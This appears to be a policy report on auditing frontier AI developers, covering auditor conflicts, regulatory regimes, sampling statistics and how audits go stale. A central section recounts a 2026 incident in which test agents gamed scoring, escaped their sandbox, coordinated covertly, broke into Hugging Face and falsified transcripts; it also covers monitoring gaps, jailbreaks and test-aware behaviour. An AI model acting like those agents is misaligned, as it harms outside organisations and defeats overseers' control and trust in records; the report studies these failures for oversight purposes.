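The example isn't unusually unlucky. If each pairing has a one-in-three chance of being free of conflicts, independently of the others, a given developer has a 30% chance of having no eligible auditor (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), a 44% chance of having exactly one, and a 26% chance of having two or more. The chance that all six developers have at least one eligible auditor is about 12%. Real conflicts aren't independent, because the most experienced auditor will have worked for nearly every developer, but that doesn't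 make the problem easier.

Developers could also use the rules to exclude a strict auditor. If Northmere expects Birch to be strict, it can hire Birch for a small, well-paid test in the spring, which disqualifies Birch from the autumn audit. To prevent this, the regulator would have to approve such jobs beforehand or forbid auditors to take them.

Having the regulator assign auditors would still be useful even with too few eligible auditors for a meaningful random draw. Much of the value of assignment in Gujarat probably came from the fact that a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor to get a better report. If the regulator appoints Birch, Northmere can't dismiss it either, however predictable the appointment was. Random choice also keeps officials from using appointments to do favours, but they can't do that anyway when only one auditor is eligible.

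The regulator could make more pairings possible by excluding people instead of whole firms, as California's 12-month bar does. Cedar could then audit Northmere, but this wouldn't help where an owner has shares in Developer 4. Longer appointments would also help, because there would be fewer to fill each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business.

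Someone would still have to check the auditors' work. Gujarat could use colleges that never competed for these audits, but only Birch or Cedar could check Alder. They might be lenient with a rival that will check them next year. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a better choice for the repeat checks and could also audit Developer 4.

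## What audits miss: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Even an auditor the developer can't dismiss may look in the wrong place. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) OpenAI and outside investigators have since published enough about the attack to show what different kinds of audit could have found beforehand.

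### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on a sealed test environment to keep the agents off the internet. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and many agents given one of these looked for ways to fool the scoring software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

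Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's systems and response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote for METR and Redwood Research, covers the agents' conduct. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

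Three kinds of safeguard failed. Isolation failed because the agents could reach each other and the internet. Monitoring failed because OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. The response failed because staff had seen earlier signs of trouble and let the testing continue. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other | The notes grow into a message board |
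| About 26 May | An internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | Agents are still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the cyber test | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI shuts the service down and makes repairs, but the leaders in charge of incident response don't grasp what the message board means; testing resumes on 7 July |
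| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and stops the test |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

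### What each kind of audit could have found

Much of what follows is inference, because it concerns audits that nobody carried out.

A yearly compliance audit would probably have found nothing. The first known attempt by an agent to get around its restrictions was on 8 May, 64 days before the break-in began. An auditor who spends six weeks a year at a company, starting on a random date, has about a 29% chance of being there for any part of those 64 days. The auditor would also have needed a reason to look at test environments. Even an auditor who read the file on the June alert might have found no fault, since the tool raised an alert, staff investigated, and someone made a decision. The decision was bad, but a compliance audit wouldn't necessarily assess its quality.

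A pre-release test couldn't have covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. An outside group, Apollo Research, did assess the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a system card dated 9 July. That was the day after the agents set up the message board they used in the attack.

Apollo argued in September that a test of the final version comes too late and could not have caught the incident. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm. METR made a similar case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a year and a half before the attack, calling pre-release tests probably necessary but insufficient.

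OpenAI's dates support Apollo's main point. Agents were leaving notes during training in May, and the research model behind the July message board had trained in that period. But the cause remains uncertain. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue this. "Could not have caught" is also slightly too strong, since OpenAI was running a test when the behaviour appeared. A test with many agents at once, a shared service and impossible tasks might well reveal it again, but questioning a single copy of the model probably wouldn't.

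An embedded assessor would have had a better chance. According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. This is also inference, and rather optimistic. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May and again in June, just as a resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw a picture of the rust. An outsider might have been less willing to let the test go on, but would first have had to learn about the alerts. Under contracts like those OpenAI signed in November, an assessor studying training incentives would have had no obvious reason to read a security alert about a test.

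Continuous monitoring set off automatic alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the agents under test ran without them.

METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, the day after the company traced the attack to its agents. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. Better monitoring could have caught the attack early, but someone with the authority to stop the test would still have had to take the alert seriously.

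### Why a careful auditor can miss the danger

A baseline may leave out the control that fails. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. A baseline written in the spring of 2026 would probably have covered the theft of model weights and models helping people build weapons, but few people would have thought to require developers to prevent agents in one test from leaving messages for agents in another.

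The contracts for outside testing have the same weakness. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract can list the targets, the forbidden systems and the conditions for stopping, and still assume that the environment works as both sides think it does. In the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. Of the affected organisations it managed to contact, two hadn't noticed. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

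A control can also pass the auditor's test and fail in use. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet, and the network controls blocked it. An auditor who made the same attempt would have recorded that the controls worked. The agent kept trying and got out another way. One blocked attempt is poor evidence that a control will hold when the attacker may be a persistent model with thousands of copies, so an auditor would do better to commission a long penetration test by other AI agents.

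Auditors depend on records, and in this case the agents had tampered with some of them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors of company accounts know that a dishonest client may falsify the books, but here the software under examination falsified its own records, which can happen even if every employee is honest. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logs only at AAL-4, their highest assurance level, but after this attack auditors seem to need them for much more ordinary work.

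Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo trained the o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. The researchers warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results. An auditor who saw only the 0.4% figure could easily underestimate how often the model would act covertly outside tests.

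More recently, the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they were supposedly talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the other person appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so auditors can't rely on searching for such remarks.

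The Hugging Face attack complicates this worry. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew they were in a test and expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts, yet they cheated anyway. They tried to disguise their actions from the scorer but not their reasoning. This made the investigation much easier, but future investigators can't count on agents leaving their reasoning undisguised.

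### What readers expect from a clean report

Accountants speak of an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks an auditor has promised and what the auditor actually promised. Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage by one model. A customer who read the system card on 9 July could have concluded that outsiders had checked whether OpenAI had its agents under control. Apollo hadn't claimed this, and its assessment didn't cover how well OpenAI's test environments were sealed or how the company responded to alerts.

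People can also take a security audit to cover much more than it does. Suppose an auditor gives limited assurance about one rule at Northmere, the fictional developer, by reporting that it found nothing to suggest staff copied model weights without two approvals. A journalist could fairly call this a clean audit, and an insurer might then lower its price for covering every kind of AI accident.

Auditors can narrow the gap by saying prominently what they didn't examine. Wijk and colleagues do this well, naming the excluded topics near the top of their report. Their statement about redactions is also useful, but it covers only information important to their conclusions. A hurried reader may take it to mean that OpenAI held back nothing important about the attack, which is a much broader claim.

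### The investigation as an audit after the event

OpenAI decided whether there would be an outside investigation of its agents and what it would cover. The company reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the break-in. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They could question staff and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

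The agreement set seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in a post, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.) This scope left out the message boards in May and most of the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems after the attack.

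The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and worked from data the company selected, though it gave them more when they asked. They couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. To read transcripts that were often millions of words long, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

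Even so, the evidence on the agents' conduct is strong. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The missing activity is unlikely to change the main account of what happened.

The investigation leaves more doubt about OpenAI. It doesn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, whether the safeguards were good enough or whether the planned repairs will work. OpenAI also redacted some context on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI hired them. The public therefore has independent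 evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them.

The work was closer to fact-finding than to what this report calls an audit, because the investigators didn't compare OpenAI's conduct with a baseline. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in the fuller inquiry METR describes, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR admits this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.

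A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence, so an airline can't choose the questions. An AI developer that invites investigators deserves some credit, but other developers may not invite any.

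### Can findings change a company without the power to compel it?

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A CDT paper she co-wrote also warns that the industry could capture its assessors and that the rules could protect established companies from new competitors.

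The weeks before the attack are good evidence for her view. OpenAI had the alerts, the staff to investigate them and full power to stop the test, but the test continued. An outsider who reported the same facts in June, with no power to insist, might have received the same answer. Assessors who spend months at a company may also become reluctant to insist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

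Findings sometimes prompt companies to act without being compelled. The clearest example is the review of OpenAI's monitoring. Besides the gaps in coverage, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI had a 61-page private report to work from, while the public got a broad summary, so this case is stronger evidence for giving a company detailed findings than for publishing them.

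Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. After its customers disclosed that models had reached real systems, the company traced the cases to a single faulty test scenario, corrected it and notified the affected organisations, according to SC Media.

Publicity probably mattered more for the September promises. NPR notes that Altman pledged "employee-like access" after details of the attack had shaken the field. The November contracts were narrower than that pledge, so public attention got assessors into the company but didn't hold OpenAI to everything it had promised.

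These examples suggest that companies will voluntarily fix a flaw when the repair is cheap and the flaw is embarrassing or dangerous to them. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix monitoring that its own agents could evade. None of the findings would have required it to abandon a profitable product, and Bogen's objection is strongest in cases where a finding would require that.

A state can apply more pressure, though it may act late. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Legislators could act sooner by giving developers a deadline for repairing serious faults and having the evaluator who found a fault check the repair. METR and Redwood could check repairs to OpenAI's monitoring, since they already know which flaws to look for.

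## How few firms and fast change alter the audit

Several older industries have a follow-up check that the audited organization has fixed its faults. AI audits mostly lack this step. The table compares the audit regimes on five other points.

| Regime | Who sets the baseline | Who picks and pays the auditor | How often | What the public sees | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
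| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | State law and the developer's own framework | The developer, if it wants an audit | No set interval | The register of auditors | The auditor can lose its registration |
| White House Accord | The companies | The company | No set interval | Nothing compulsory | A board committee sees to repairs |
| EU AI Act | EU law and a voluntary Code; developers set their own risk tolerance | The European Commission | No schedule | Very little | Orders, withdrawal of the model, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
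| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The claims and tasks in each contract | OpenAI picks; each contract sets the terms | Four months in Apollo's case | The assessors' findings; OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions | No set penalty |
| Pentagon's CMMC, Level 2 | US government | The supplier | Every three years, until the suspension | The requirements, but no scores | No certificate, so no contract that needs one |
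| ICAO | Member states | ICAO | No fixed cycle | Scores and red flags | A repair plan; other states may restrict airlines |
| EU platform audits | EU law, often with the platform's own definitions | The platform | Yearly | Redacted audit and repair reports | No automatic penalty |
| Nuclear, NRC | US government | The NRC picks; plants pay fees | All year | Findings and performance categories | More inspection, or shutdown |
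| Nuclear, INPO | The industry's institute | INPO picks; operators pay dues | About every two years | Normally nothing | Peer pressure, insurance costs, suspension |
| Gujarat experiment | State pollution limits | Researchers assigned auditors; a common pool paid | Yearly, over three seasons | Readings went to the plant and regulator | Closure or loss of electricity, mainly for extreme pollution |

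Most of these auditors rely heavily on records that the audited body keeps, and most regimes withhold part of the result from the public. The regimes differ more in who can act on a bad result. Some officials control something the audited party needs. The Pentagon can refuse a contract, the NRC can keep a reactor shut, and American aviation officials can stop a country's airlines from adding routes. The Illinois Attorney General can sue for a fine, and the European Commission can go further and take a model off the market.

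The American AI schemes also leave developers an unusually large part in writing the baseline.

### What few firms change

The Pentagon has more than 100,000 suppliers, so it has to choose which to inspect, and a careless supplier may avoid inspection. The White House Accord has six signatories, so auditors could examine all of them every year. It would be harder to choose what to examine inside each company, since a favourable selection of models, months or employees can hide as much as a favourable selection of companies.

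Examining every firm takes many specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match each role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as work for a profession that doesn't exist. To make more specialists available, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting someone who recently left a developer work on one narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

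With so few firms, anonymous statistics can also reveal which firm failed. ICAO can announce that 11 states have unresolved security concerns without identifying them, because it has 193 members. If a regulator announced that one of six AI developers had failed on weight security, the five that passed could say so, and everyone would know which one had failed.

Averages can reveal a company's result too. Suppose the six developers average 70 points, and the average drops to 65 when a seventh joins and the others' scores stay the same. The seventh must have scored 35 (7 × 65 − 6 × 70). The regulator therefore has to decide which results to publish under a company's name and which to keep confidential.

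Each client also provides a larger share of the auditor's fees. In other fields, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of frontier AI may find it difficult to stay below that limit, and that it may have to be higher. Even an auditor whose only clients were all six developers, each paying the same amount, would get 17% of its fees from each. A firm that audited two developers a year for $1 million each would need about $4.7 million in other fees to keep each client under 15%, or $8 million to keep each under 10%.

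A large accounting firm easily has that much other business, but a small group that studies only frontier models probably doesn't. Raising the limit would make the small group eligible but leave it just as dependent. Paying auditors from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would deal with the dependence.

Where the rules are vague, auditors often fall back on industry best practice. In such a small industry, best practice may be whatever one company does. If Northmere, the fictional developer, has the best protection for model weights, an auditor who compares it with best practice is comparing it with itself. If Northmere then relaxes its two-person rule, the standard may drop for everyone.

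A developer can also try to write the law that governs its audits. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and their models. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to tell the department.

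Anthropic's approach is stricter than Illinois law in one respect. The framework behind the bill would cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earn little, while Illinois considers only revenue. But only the Commerce Department could try to stop a dangerous model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. Congress has competing proposals, and it will need them because a company that drafts its own baseline is likely to choose duties it already finds easy to meet.

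Withdrawing approval from a leading AI developer would hurt its customers and investors, and the developer knows this. The Pentagon can often buy a part elsewhere when a small supplier loses its certificate, but if a leading AI developer lost its approval, every customer that had built software on its models would have to find a replacement. There may also soon be many more investors, since Anthropic began presenting its proposed share offering to the market on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*.

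Smaller sanctions are more believable. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that the company suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June and began restoring it on 1 July. It launched another model in the meantime, so losing two products for 19 days didn't stop the business. A regulator could suspend one model or delay the next launch. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises businesses that use AI to consider ways of switching off its autonomous functions. If more customers did this, suspending a model would disrupt them less, and developers would have more reason to take the threat of suspension seriously.

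### How much six clean releases can prove

With few firms, auditors also have few major decisions to check. Suppose Northmere releases six models in a year, and its auditor confirms that every release followed the company's procedure. How strong is this as evidence that the procedure is reliable?

Assume that each release has the same unknown chance p of breaking the procedure. The chance of n clean releases in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

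(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean checks in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Six clean releases therefore can't rule out a procedure that fails more than one time in three. The 39% is an upper limit, though, not the most likely rate. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance of failure at the next release at one in eight, and the chance of at least one failure in the next six at 46%.

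The upper bound also assumes that failures are independent and that the auditor notices every one. But the same managers approve every release under similar pressure, so one bad habit could affect all of them. If the six releases always succeeded or failed together, they would count as a single check, with an upper bound of 95%. If the releases were independent but the auditor caught only half of the failures, the upper bound would double to 79%.

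For the past year, however, the auditor has examined all six releases rather than a sample. If the checks were sound, Northmere never broke its procedure that year. That is enough for an official deciding on a fine for the year. An insurer pricing next year's policy needs to know about future releases, by which time Northmere may have new managers, a different procedure and more capable models.

Auditors can get larger samples by checking smaller events, such as the copying of model weights. But finding that 299 copies were properly approved doesn't show whether the people who decide on a release listen to bad news. Sampling also reveals little about dangers that haven't appeared yet. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the evaluator Transluce, made this objection to sampling random conversations with a model, telling Krywko that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

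### How quickly a yearly audit goes out of date

Anthropic publishes its launch dates, so it is a convenient example. It launched models on 11 dates between 5 February and 7 October 2026, and introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps between these 12 dates averaged 25 days and ranged from six to 58.

No law required a yearly audit of Anthropic in 2026. If one had, the number of launches too late to be included would have depended on when the auditors stopped collecting evidence.

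| Last day of evidence | Launch dates after it, up to 9 November |
|---|---|
| 31 March | 10 |
| 30 June | 6 |
| 30 September | 2 |

Suppose the auditors stopped collecting evidence on 30 June and took three months to write their report, and Anthropic published it 30 days later, the limit Illinois has set. The report would have come out on 30 October, after five more launches. It would also have recorded that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the company began restoring access to them on 1 July.

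The count gives a small, cheap model like Haiku 5.5 the same weight as a flagship, which exaggerates the problem somewhat. But it also leaves out models that companies use only internally and changes made between launches. Anthropic launched no models between 24 July and 1 September, but its *Claude Platform release notes* have entries for 11 dates in that period. Many of these changes, such as a decision on prices, hardly matter for safety. But on 19 August, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Claude operate a web browser. The company also let agents on customers' own systems use and update stored memories. An auditor who tested the agents in July would have tested them without these abilities.

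Safeguards can change during a test. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a way around OpenAI's safeguards) in GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing had confirmed the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. The institute's finding was useful to OpenAI, but the institute couldn't properly test the version that customers got.

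### Keeping the findings current

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and general security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the settings and behaviour that change fastest. This makes sense in outline, but each kind of check has its own drawbacks.

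The easiest remedy is to attach an expiry condition to each finding. An auditor of Northmere could write that a finding on the security of model weights holds until the company changes its storage system or its rule on who can approve copying the weights. Brundage and colleagues propose a certificate that names the model version, safety settings and release method it depends on. After a material change, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower one.

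This adds little to the cost of the audit, but someone has to notice the change. That will usually be the developer, which has a reason to call the change minor, and the field hasn't agreed on how large a change must be to count. At Anthropic, a certificate for "the company's newest model" would have lapsed about every 25 days, and readers would soon ignore the lapses. An expired finding also doesn't show whether the system is still safe.

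A triggered review can answer that question, because a release or an incident brings the auditor back, but it costs much more. Separate engagements for twelve launches a year would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level on the scale by Brundage and colleagues. Reviewing only what had changed should be cheaper. Time may be a bigger problem than money, since Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 six days after Opus 5.5. A three-week review has to begin before the release, while engineers may still be changing the safeguards, and could then end like the test of GPT-5.5.

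Illinois law already includes two events that could serve as triggers. According to LegiScan, large developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the software vendor Carahsoft, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislators could require developers to notify the auditor at the same time. These triggers would still miss a dangerous model that a company never plans to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, unless the start of a large training run was also a trigger.

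Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody announces. It suits copies of weights particularly well, because software can compare every copy with its approvals, while a sample could miss one bad copy among 1,000. Monitoring could cost several million dollars a year at the higher assurance levels, and the software could give thieves another way into the systems that hold the weights.

Someone also has to understand the software's reports. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. And if Northmere's engineers rely on the auditor's alarm to stop unapproved copies, the alarm becomes one of Northmere's controls, and the auditor is then checking its own work.

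An auditor can instead examine the company's procedure for handling change. At Northmere, the auditor would find out who decides that a model is ready, which test results they must see first, and what happened the last time a test went badly. One audit would cover every model that goes through the procedure. At AAL-2, the moderate level, it might cost $1 million or a little more, much less than 12 separate reviews.

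Other industries already have rules for changes that happen after an organisation is certified or approved. Brundage and colleagues point out that organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

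People can follow a good procedure and still approve a dangerous model, especially if the danger is new. There are also few releases to judge the procedure by. Even after 12 releases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 22%.

For frontier developers, the best use of scarce auditors seems to be a yearly audit of how they handle change, with shorter reviews of the most capable new models. Every report should state the conditions under which it expires, since this adds little work. Continuous monitoring is justified for events that software can recognise and that could be disastrous if missed even once, such as the copying of model weights or a connection out of a test environment. It is not suited to a manager's decision to ignore a warning, because software can't recognise that.

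### Updating the baseline

The baseline also has to change as new dangers appear. As Ziosi points out, rules made too early may not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The state laws deal with this by letting developers revise their own frameworks, which Illinois requires them to do every year. This is quick, but it lets developers control the standard.

Legislatures could take over more of this work, but they are slow, and several would be doing it at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. Developers can therefore prepare for much of the three laws together, apart from the Illinois audit. The laws will have less in common as each state updates its own rules.

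Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which wants a federal solution, warns that conflicting state laws would be costly and hurt start-ups. Her complaint is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for these, because their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker also wants federal rules, but ones that build on state laws instead of overriding them, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

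One solution is for the law to state the desired outcome and let a technical body update the tests. For example, the law could require that a developer's weights be safe from a criminal group helped by one employee. The technical body would decide which attacks an auditor should try each year.

California has taken a small step toward audits that can keep up with change. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. When those standards are revised, auditors can update their procedures without waiting for a new law.

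A technical body could revise the tests every six months and add urgent ones after an incident. Engineers from the developers should advise it, because they know the systems best. But with only six developers, the engineers shouldn't vote, since they would be voting on their own employers' audits.

Developers would also need notice of new requirements, but long notice periods are risky when models change this fast. A company that launches a model every 25 days could launch seven under the old rule during a six-month transition. Six months may be acceptable for a new reporting format, but 30 days seems more sensible for a rule on sealing test environments.

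Each revision makes it harder to compare results across years. Suppose Northmere met 45 of 50 requirements in 2028. For 2029, the technical body drops five outdated requirements, all of which Northmere had met, and adds 15 new ones.

| | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 45 of 50 met (90%) | 51 of 60 met (85%) |
| The 45 requirements in both years | 40 met (89%) | 43 met (96%) |
| The 15 new requirements | – | 8 met (53%) |

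Northmere's total score fell by five points even though it did better on the requirements that applied in both years. The auditor should therefore report those requirements separately from the new ones. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the company or the baseline has changed, which is a difficulty outsiders have with INPO's secret ratings.

A score on shared requirements becomes less useful over time. Companies learn how to pass the familiar tests, and the requirements that survive several revisions may have little to do with the newest dangers. After a major revision, auditors could apply both the old and the new baseline for one year. This would add work for auditors, who are already scarce, but readers could see how much of the change in a company's score came from the revision.
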